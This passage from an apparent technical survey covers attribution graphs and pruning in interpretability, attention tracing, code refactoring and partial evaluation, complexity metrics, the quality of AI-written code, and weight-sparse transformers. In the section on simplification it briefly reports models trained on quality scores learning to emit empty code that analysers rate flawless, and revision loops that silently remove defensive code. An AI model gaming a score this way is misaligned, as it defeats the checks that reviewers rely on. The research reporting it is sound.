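The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes, and the candidates for the next word. The edge from feature *s* to node *t* has the weight

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*),

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, and *w* is how much *t*'s input rises for each unit of that activation. To get *w*, the tool adds up every route from *s* to *t* through attention heads and the residual stream. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

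Suppose a toy graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" has four nodes: the token "Dallas", an error node, a Texas feature and the output "Austin". "Dallas" contributes 3 to the Texas feature and the error node contributes 1, so the feature's activation is 4. Each unit of that activation adds 0.75 to the logit for "Austin", so the edge from the feature to the output has weight 3. "Austin" also receives −1 directly from "Dallas" and 1 from the error node.

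To measure influence, the method takes absolute values and divides the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1:

| Into | From "Dallas" | From the error node | From the Texas feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Austin" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

These shares form a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. *A* contains the paths of one edge, *A*² those of two edges, and so on, so the sum over all paths is

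*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The second form follows because (*I* − *A*)(*I* + *A* + *A*² + …) = *I*. The graph has no loops, so the series ends.

In the example, no path has more than two edges. "Dallas" reaches "Austin" directly with strength 0.20 and through the Texas feature with strength 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, for an influence of 0.65. The error node's influence is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.35, and the Texas feature's is 0.60. These three numbers are the "Austin" row of *B*. When a graph has several candidate next words, the method averages their rows, weighting each by its word's probability. Because the method uses absolute values, a high influence doesn't show whether a node promoted or suppressed the output.

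Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones up to a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. In the toy graph, "Dallas" and the Texas feature hold 1.25 of the total 1.60, or 78%. Adding the error node would exceed the limit, so pruning drops it, and a reader of the pruned graph wouldn't see that about a third of the influence originated from an unexplained source. A second step removes weak edges. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, and pruning typically leaves about one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

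### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features that play the same part on the prompt into supernodes. One of Ameisen and colleagues' grouped graphs explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95:

1. Features on the two numbers respond to the last digits, the exact numbers, and the rough sizes.
2. At the equals sign, lookup features respond to combinations. One responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Others respond to combinations of rough sizes.
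3. The lookup features activate features for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5" and "about 92".
4. Together these activate features for sums ending in 95, which raise the logit for "95".

Step 2 is unavoidable because of how features work. Let *g*(*x*) and *h*(*y*) be what the two numbers contribute to a feature's input. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

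[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)].

If both brackets on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right is too, so the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network built this way can't recognise sums in general in a single step.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of supernodes' activations in the original model. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the whole last-digit path but left the rough size mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Reversing the rough-size features weakened the size path but left the last digit intact.

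The graph correctly predicts which part of the answer will change, but the new digit doesn't follow any simple rule. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model output 91.

Researchers can check the labels unusually strictly for addition, because they can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues had mistaken a 6-plus-9 feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5 when they judged it only from ordinary text examples. They expect such mistakes to be worse for less orderly subjects, such as the many slightly different kinds of refusal.

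### How much the graph accounts for

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence runs through features. The replacement score, 0.65 in the toy graph, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged over nodes with more weight on influential ones. It gives partial credit, so it is usually higher than the replacement score.

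A representative graph for the 18-layer model scores 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 when each layer has separate features. Even in the better graph, 39% of the influence comes from nodes that nobody can interpret. The paper's simplified diagrams leave out more, including necessary but dull features such as "this is a math problem". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams.

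Unusual inputs can be much harder to trace. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for password-stealing code written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like it. Safety reviewers are likely to care most about prompts like this.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, much as a dynamic slice leaves out branches that didn't run. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. If it wrongly recognises a name and invents an answer, part of the explanation is that these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and a made-up Michael Batkin.

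### Checking a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the copy, so researchers test it by changing features in the original model. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating feature B, and B activating feature C. If the researchers suppress A while holding attention fixed, B is almost certain to fall, because the graph's edge from A to B already measures that effect. They therefore learn mainly from what happens to C.

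Ameisen and colleagues' tests on single prompts were fairly lenient. They usually changed whole supernodes and checked whether downstream features rose or fell. They tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. To change the output noticeably, they often had to push features to negative values instead of zero, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

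In a broader test across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The researchers also made the same change in the original model and the copy. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The effects diverged over further layers, more in size than in direction, so a short stretch of a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

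### Why the model attended where it did

With attention frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended to one word and not another. For some prompts, that is the only interesting question. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it follows "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the question, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

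Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to answer this. A head's attention weights come from scores, one for each pair of positions. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that is looking (the query) and at the position it might look at (the key). If the query stream is a sum of features *u*ᵢ with activations *a*ᵢ, and the key stream a sum of features *v*ⱼ with activations *b*ⱼ, then

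score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ · *Mv*ⱼ) + bias and error terms,

where *M* is a matrix built from the head's weights. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so a reader can list the pairs that did most to attract the head's attention.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the missing part has two steps. First, some heads carry the information from "Aunt" to "Sally", because they attend from a first name to a title just before it. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads, and suspect that other heads compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

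In the multiple-choice case, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct. The graph suggests that these features arise from features for 1945 as the year the war ended, combined with others. The method also explained how the model handled a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". Some heads attend to adjectives when an "opposite" feature is active, and suppressing that feature made the model offer synonyms of "small".

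The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid tracing all of them, Kamath and colleagues use features of the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads. But these features don't bypass the MLPs as a transcoder does, so effects through MLPs are no longer linear, and the graph may be more specific to its prompt. The method explains a head's attention scores but not its final attention weights, which depend on how the scores at all positions compare.

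*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores in a related way and measures how much of each score its features leave unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention has no effect. Accounting for 90% of the attention behind an edge then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads on average than in ordinary GPT-2.

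### Grouping features automatically

An experienced analyst needs about two hours per prompt to read these graphs, according to an account cited in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). Much of that time goes into labelling features and sorting them into supernodes.

Their alternative, probe prompting, sorts features by how they respond to a few related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five variations on it. The tool records where each feature is most active in each variation, and fixed rules assign the feature a role, such as detecting a word or making one more likely to be the next output. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

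One feature in the Dallas graph shows why a single prompt isn't enough to label a feature. The rules label it as promoting the word "capital" because, on variations of the prompt, it is active on "the" and "as" as well as "is", and most strongly right before "capital". On the original prompt, it is most active on "is", so it could be mistaken for a feature that detects that word.

To test the feature labels on Gemma 2, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. For example, when the prompt was about a city in Indiana, they suppressed the features labelled for Indiana and its capital, amplified those for Minnesota, and checked whether the model now named Saint Paul. They let attention change, which makes this a harder test than Ameisen and colleagues' interventions. As a control, they used the same number of random features from the same layers. The table gives the share of successful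 swaps.

| What the prompt asks for | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Features picked only for their high influence also did worse than the labelled ones in all four domains. The success rates are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of concepts for each pair, searched over strengths, and kept the best result. They gave the random features a similar search, so that comparison is fair, but an analyst who tried one standard setting would succeed less often. A successful swap shows only that the labelled features can steer the answer, and the model may have used them differently on the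 original prompt.

Birardi and Paulo also compared their supernodes with ones made by a person. With Dallas as the target, their features redirected the answer from 40 of the other 49 states, and the human-labelled features did so from 38. However, only the Dallas graph was labelled by a person, so the features to suppress came from probe prompting in both cases. The automatic version has 458 features, compared with 21 in the human-labelled one. This probably explains much of its higher completeness (0.83 against 0.70), but a person would also need longer to check it. Processing takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single graphics processor.

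A cheaper option is to have a language model group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and asked it to form supernodes. This cost about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one. The model found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. According to Patel and colleagues, *ADAG* (2026) automates the same step for graphs of ordinary MLP neurons by clustering them based on their attributions.

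Patel and colleagues also used their method to search for graphs worth reading. They annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a second language model rate them, and read the top ten. Two were interesting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. When they let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests it had planned ahead. They didn't estimate how many interesting graphs the rating missed.

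### Edges that survive every pruning setting

The pruning threshold is a matter of judgement, and it changes the result a lot. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same graph under several settings and keeps only the edges that survive in all of them. It varies the thresholds for nodes and edges in opposite directions, so one setting keeps few nodes but many edges between them, and another does the reverse. If both thresholds went from loose to strict together, the strictest graph would lie inside all the others, and the method would just return that graph.

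On Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), two graphs of the same prompt made with different settings shared on average only about a third of their combined edges. The edges that appeared under all nine settings formed a circuit about 40 times smaller than the union of the graphs. A reader who sees only one pruned graph can't tell which of its edges appear under all nine settings.

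Parekh reports that the small circuits retain 81% of the total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama, but these figures are hard to interpret. In a separate analysis, the edges that survived every setting retained 78% of the influence, and a different group of edges carried 45%. Since 78% and 45% add up to 123%, they can't both be shares of the same total.

The patching results are more useful. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the values of a circuit's nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Patching the stable circuits moved the output by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Patching every node that appeared under any setting moved it by 34.2, so the stable circuits miss a good part of the mechanism.

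An edge's stability also correlated only weakly with the estimated effect of removing it (rank correlation 0.29). Because all nine graphs use the same transcoder and the same frozen attention, an edge produced solely by a transcoder error can appear in all of them.

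## Rewriting code into a simpler form

Slicing and debloating remove code but leave the remaining lines mostly unchanged, so the result can still be clumsy. Programmers can also rewrite code to do the same thing more simply, which is called refactoring.

A simpler rewrite can replace the original code or serve only as a copy for the reviewer to read. If it replaces the original, the reviewer reads the code that will run, and the main risk is that the rewrite breaks something other code relied on. A mistake in a reading copy is worse for review, because the reviewer may approve a fault that exists only in the original.

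### Simplifying a padded function

Here is a padded version of `total`, without the logging and the banner:

```
def multiply(a, b):
    return a * b

def total(price, qty, country, coupon):
    x = multiply(price, qty)
    debug = False
    if debug:
        print(x)
    if country == "UK":
        if coupon == "SAVE10":
            x = x * 0.9
        if qty > 100:
            x = x * 0.8
        return x * 1.2
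    else:
        if coupon == "SAVE10":
            x = x * 0.9
        if qty > 100:
            x = x * 0.8
        return x
```

Four kinds of rewrite cut it from 19 lines of code to 10:

- **Removing dead code.** `debug` is always `False`, so the three lines that involve it can go.
- **Inlining.** Writing `price * qty` in place of the call to `multiply` makes the helper function unnecessary.
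- **Merging duplicates.** Both branches apply the same discounts, so a single copy can move above the country test.
- **Renaming.** Calling `x` `net` saves no lines, but the reader no longer has to work out what it stands for.

```
def total(price, qty, country, coupon):
    net = price * qty
    if coupon == "SAVE10":
        net = net * 0.9
    if qty > 100:
        net = net * 0.8
    if country == "UK":
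        return net * 1.2
    else:
        return net
```

Each step relies on a fact that someone has to check. Deleting `multiply` breaks the program if another file uses it. Merging is riskier for a reviewer because it can hide a fault. Suppose the second copy of the coupon line had 0.09 instead of 0.9. A careless merge would either silently correct the fault or spread it to British customers, and a reviewer who saw only the merged code couldn't tell that the copies had differed.

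### Fixing an argument

Partial evaluation simplifies a function by fixing some of its arguments and doing in advance all the work that depends only on them. If *p* takes a fixed argument *s* and a remaining argument *d*, the specialised program *p*ₛ must satisfy

*p*ₛ(*d*) = *p*(*s*, *d*) for every *d*.

Take the original `total` from the first section and fix `country` to `"UK"`:

1. The condition on line 8 becomes `"UK" == "UK"`, which is true, so the line shrinks to `tax = 0.2`.
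2. Line 11 becomes `net * (1 + 0.2)`, or `net * 1.2`, and line 8 is no longer needed.
3. The same substitution turns lines 9 and 10 into `show("Thanks!")`.
4. The other lines depend on unknown arguments, so they stay.

```
def total_uk(price, qty, coupon):
    net = price * qty
    log_order(price, qty)
    if coupon == "SAVE10":
        net = net * 0.9
    if qty > 100:
        net = net * 0.8
    show("Thanks!")
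    return net * 1.2
```

This version is correct for every British order. (The static specialisers used for debloating work in a similar way.) It does not show what customers elsewhere pay, so a reviewer would not see a fault in the `else 0` on line 8. It also drops the name `tax`, so a reader has to guess where 1.2 comes from.

Partial evaluation can also make code longer. If the evaluator can determine that a loop runs 50 times, it may write out the body 50 times. By contrast, fixing all four arguments to their values from the run in the first section leaves only the two calls and `return 120`.

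### Complexity scores

Tools that look for code in need of simplification often rank functions by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give the formula as

*G* = *E* − *N* + 2*P*,

where *N* is the number of nodes in a graph of the possible routes through the code, *E* the number of edges, and *P* the number of separate pieces. For a single function, this equals the number of decision points plus one. The simplified `total` has 8 nodes and 10 edges, so it scores 10 − 8 + 2 = 4, which matches its three `if`s plus one. The padded version scores 7.

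The score fell here as the code got simpler, but it misses much of what makes code hard to follow. Renaming `x` to `net` makes the code clearer but doesn't change the score. Moving each discount into its own function lowers the highest score from 4 to 2, although the reader now has to look in three places.

Evidence that such scores track understanding is mixed. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics added little information after accounting for size. A variant called cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to nesting, does somewhat better. In a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 snippets, it correlated with how long people took to understand code and how hard they found it, but the results were mixed for correct understanding, which matters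 most to a reviewer.

Asking a language model to judge readability isn't a reliable fix either. Kadam cites a benchmark where model scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

### How AI-written code differs

AI-written functions are about as readable as human ones by automated measures, but they have different problems. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared code from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, with human code written before 2022 for 2,735 Python tasks. The AI version scored higher in 57% of comparisons on functions from real projects and 51% on programming puzzles.

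The scores came from a statistical model trained on 360 snippets that people had labelled. It agreed with those labels only about three-quarters of the time, so it could easily miss a modest difference. Two of the researchers therefore read samples of paired code and recorded what was wrong with the less readable snippet in each pair:

| Problem | Human code | AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
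| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

These counts are hard to turn into rates, because the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs but list only 365 problems. They still clearly show that human authors tend to explain too little and models tend to write too much. The AI code also had redundant variables, unexplained library calls and unnecessary blank lines. Ye and colleagues had picked the most readable of the five models' answers for each task, so typical AI code may have more of these problems.

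Whether AI code is more complex than human code also depends on the programming language. Xu and colleagues compared AI solutions to 200 contest problems with human solutions written before 2020. Every model wrote Python with higher cyclomatic complexity than the human code, but in C and C++ all but one wrote code with lower complexity. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and contest code is a poor guide to commercial software.

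Single functions also hide what happens as a program grows. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, had 15 models build 36 programs in stages, 196 in total. At each stage, the agent received a new requirement and had to extend its own earlier code without seeing the tests. They measured two kinds of decline:

- **Verbosity** is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.
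- **Erosion** is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions with cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function counts as its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines.

A program with ten functions like the simplified `total` (complexity 4, ten lines) and one function of complexity 12 and 100 lines would have an erosion of 120 / (120 + 126) = 0.49. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements on 473 human-maintained Python repositories:

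| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared logic into a helper. Duplication nearly doubled over the average run, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed. This suggests that merging duplicates would simplify such code more than tidying individual lines. Ye and colleagues found little duplication, but they looked at one function at a time.

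The comparison with human code is somewhat biased against the agents. Orlanski and colleagues based some of the 137 patterns on habits they had seen in agents, which probably raises the agents' verbosity scores. Nobody asked the agents to clean up their code between stages, either. When a prompt listed the habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But code generally still got worse at about the same rate from stage to stage, and the share of stages where GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

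Code from newer models may need less cleanup. Kadam ran the same benchmark on 13 models current in October 2026 and found that those that solved more repository-level tasks had much less erosion (correlation −0.97).

### Checking a rewrite

The easiest check is to run the program's existing tests on the new version. As with debloating, the rewrite can still break behaviour that the tests don't cover.

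Differential testing runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers in advance, so a tool can try millions of inputs. It still misses differences that appear only on inputs it never generates. If it generates coupon codes from six random capital letters and digits, there are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possibilities, and a million attempts would have about a 0.05% chance of including `SAVE10`. A generator that picks values from the program's own text would find that code quickly, but conditions that depend on a calculation are harder to trigger. The tool also compares only the outputs it records, so if it records only return values, it won't detect that the rewrite has stopped logging orders.

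An equivalence proof covers every input. Apart from the dead condition, the padded and simplified versions of `total` contain three distinct yes-or-no conditions, so there are eight cases to compare. For a large British order with the coupon, both return price × quantity × 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.2, and the other seven cases also match. Equivalence is much harder to prove for programs with loops, and no procedure can decide it for every pair of programs.

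A proof also depends on how it models the computer. Suppose someone simplifies the code further by multiplying by 0.72 when both discounts apply. The result is the same in ordinary arithmetic, but computers round decimal fractions. For 128 items at 1 each, sent abroad with the coupon, the old version returns 92.16000000000001 and the new one returns 92.16. The difference wouldn't matter to a shop, but it would make a test for exact equality fail.

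All the comparisons between old and new code treat the old version as correct. If the original mistakenly has 0.09 on the coupon line, a rewrite that keeps this value passes differential testing and can be proved equivalent. Finding the mistake requires a separate statement of what the price should be, which a later section covers.

### When simplification changed behaviour

Kadam also ran controlled tests of ten techniques for improving generated code. One, an analyser loop, resembles automatic simplification. Static analysers list problems in the code, the model revises it, and the loop keeps the revision only if it has fewer problems and passes the example tests in the task. The table compares the loop with a single attempt and with best-of-four, which generates four separate solutions, discards those that fail the example tests, and picks the one with the fewest problems. The figures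 are for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

| | Single attempt | Analyser loop | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability problems per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 10.2 | 19.2 |
| Cognitive complexity per function | 9.8 | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Readability, rated 1–5 by a language model | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Correct on HumanEval+ (short Python problems) | 96.1% | 86.1% | 94.0% |
| Correct on recent contest problems | 27.7% | 28.5% | 29.1% |

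The loop removed over 60% of the problems that the analysers could detect. On the other quality measures, the code improved little, and best-of-four did at least as well. On HumanEval+, the pass rate on the hidden tests fell by ten points, even though every accepted revision had passed the example tests.

The loss doesn't appear on contest problems published after the model's training. Kadam suggests that Gemma may have seen the HumanEval+ problems before, or that scores near 100% have little room to move except down. But the contest results are too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to about six points.

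Other studies in Kadam's review show more direct damage:

- In a benchmark of non-functional improvements to real repositories, at most 70% of agents' valid outputs preserved the program's functions while making the improvement.
- Adding a static-analysis check to a loop of repeated revisions raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the analyser's rules missed the removal of defensive code.
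- Models trained only to raise quality scores learned to produce empty code or comments, which an analyser rates as flawless.

The second case is the most worrying for a reviewer, because it repeats the debloaters' mistake of deleting checks that seldom run.

Kadam compared 66 techniques on Gemma 4 31B against generating several solutions and choosing one. Only one technique beat that approach on its main goal by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce. Choosing among complete solutions also avoids editing code that already works, but it only helps before the code is written.

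### Reviewing one rule instead of many edits

When a model simplifies code in 200 places, a reviewer has 200 edits to check. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, propose that the model write a small program that makes the edits, so that a person can review the program once. Their method works like this:

1. The model sees three examples of code before and after the change and describes the change in words, revising the description up to ten times.
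2. It writes a rule as a Python function that takes a program's syntax tree (its parsed structure) and returns the changed tree.
3. The researchers' system runs the rule on ten examples. If one fails, the model explains why and tries again, up to 50 times.

They tested this with Llama 3.1 on 16 transformations of short Python programs. The table shows how often the output matched the expected code exactly, compared with asking the model to rewrite each program directly.

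| Transformation | Direct rewriting | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Combine nested `if`s | 68% | 100% |
| Remove `if` branches that can never run | 88% | 99% |
| Remove unused variables | 77% | 96% |
| Turn a loop into a list comprehension | 43% | 86% |
| All 16 | 60% | 95% |

The rules occasionally failed to apply where they should have, which never happened with direct rewriting. A missed simplification does little harm, so this is a good tradeoff for a reviewer. The gap in exact matches may overstate the rules' advantage, because a direct rewrite that was correct but worded differently counted as wrong. Newer models would probably also make fewer errors when rewriting directly. The programs averaged 11 lines, so the results don't show how well the rules would work on large ones.

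A reviewer still has to judge whether the rule preserves behaviour, since the method copies whatever the examples do. One of the 16 transformations deliberately duplicates loops, which changes what a program does. Even the rule that replaces `x + 0` with `x`, which scored 100%, isn't always safe. If `x` is text, Python stops with an error at `x + 0`, but the simplified program carries on. A reviewer can catch this once, in the rule, and restrict the rule to numbers.

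The rules averaged 34 lines, so writing one is worthwhile only for a change that recurs often and follows the same pattern each time. A rule can delete every unused variable, but deciding whether to merge two nearly identical blocks, or what to call `x`, takes a separate judgement in each case.

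## Replacing a network with a sparser one or a readable program

Researchers have tried something similar to refactoring with neural networks, either by training a simpler network from the start or by moving a network's work into a program. As with refactored code, the result can replace the original or serve as a copy for reviewers to read. A replacement also has to perform well enough to be worth using.

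### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron takes input from every number in the residual stream and can change all of them. Tracing a single neuron in GPT-2 small means following 768 weights in and 768 weights out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

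Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights that were largest in magnitude in every matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half the weights in a matrix of 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7 would leave 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. They kept all the weights at the start, then gradually lowered the share to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

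They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained masks, much as Edge Pruning does, to find the smallest circuit that performed the task well enough. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. For the same task performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well overall. When they ablated only the circuit, the model did badly on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

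One of these circuits decides how to close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight. In the circuits of earlier sections, by contrast, one edge could stand for everything that passes between two heads. Given `print("hello`, the circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one MLP neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
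2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to set its attention, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the last position. A positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

Another circuit helped Gao and colleagues predict an error. The task is to close a list with `]` or, if the list is nested, with `]]`. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.07. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens average 0.10, so the model correctly writes `]]`, and one in 20 averages 0.05, so it writes `]`. But two in 40 also average 0.05, so the model would wrongly close that nested list with `]`. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of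 similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also caused errors in the sparse model by raising the average.

These cases are favourable because the team chose three circuits that looked simple. Interpreting each one by hand took a researcher about a day. The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and the team doubts that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing the task.

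### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the size limit as a challenge.

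One way around this problem is to keep using a dense model and study a sparse one to understand it. The team trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest that the two models represent these facts in corresponding places, but they don't show that the dense model computes its answer the way the sparse circuit does.

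Small circuits also don't explain what most of the remaining weights do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied MLP weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places, for example "the previous token is a quotation mark". They then restored the weight only where the function applied, and separately only where it did not.

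Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the positions a description picks out reduces the rise to 0.0002, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions reduces the rise to 0.0009, those positions account for 10%. A description passes if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and it picks out no more than half of all positions. On text that the language model had not seen, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes. Even a passing description covers only when a weight matters, so a reader would still have to work out what the weight does there.

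*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits activations instead of weights by letting only the most active neurons in each MLP pass on a value. It reports readable circuits and finds that moderately widening the model can offset the loss in performance.

### Splitting existing weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an ordinary trained network into parts that add up to the original weights. Any one input should need only a few of these parts. A transcoder instead approximates the network's MLPs with a different kind of function, so its features can be hard to relate to the original weights.

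For example, suppose a matrix doubles its first input and triples its second. It is the sum of one part that only doubles the first input and another that only triples the second. On the input (1, 0), the second part outputs zero, so leaving it out doesn't change the result. In a real network, the useful parts don't correspond to single inputs, and training has to find them.

In the first version of the method, each part was as large as the whole network, which made it slow. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the method's compute and its sensitivity to settings, and tested it on toy models. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it took less compute because it used much simpler parts and trained a function to estimate which ones each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, VPD,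 in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It is the first version to cover a whole language model.

VPD writes each weight matrix as

*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ + Δ,

where part *i* measures how far the incoming activations point along *v*ᵢ and writes a proportional amount in the direction *u*ᵢ. Δ is whatever the parts fail to cover, and training keeps it small. For each input, a small network gives every part an importance *g*ᵢ between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies each part by some number *m*ᵢ between *g*ᵢ and 1 and runs the model. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, while a part with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. Training minimises several things together:

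- the KL divergence between the original model's output and the output with shrunken parts, both for random choices of *m*ᵢ and for choices that an optimiser makes to do as much damage as possible
- the total importance, so that each input needs few parts
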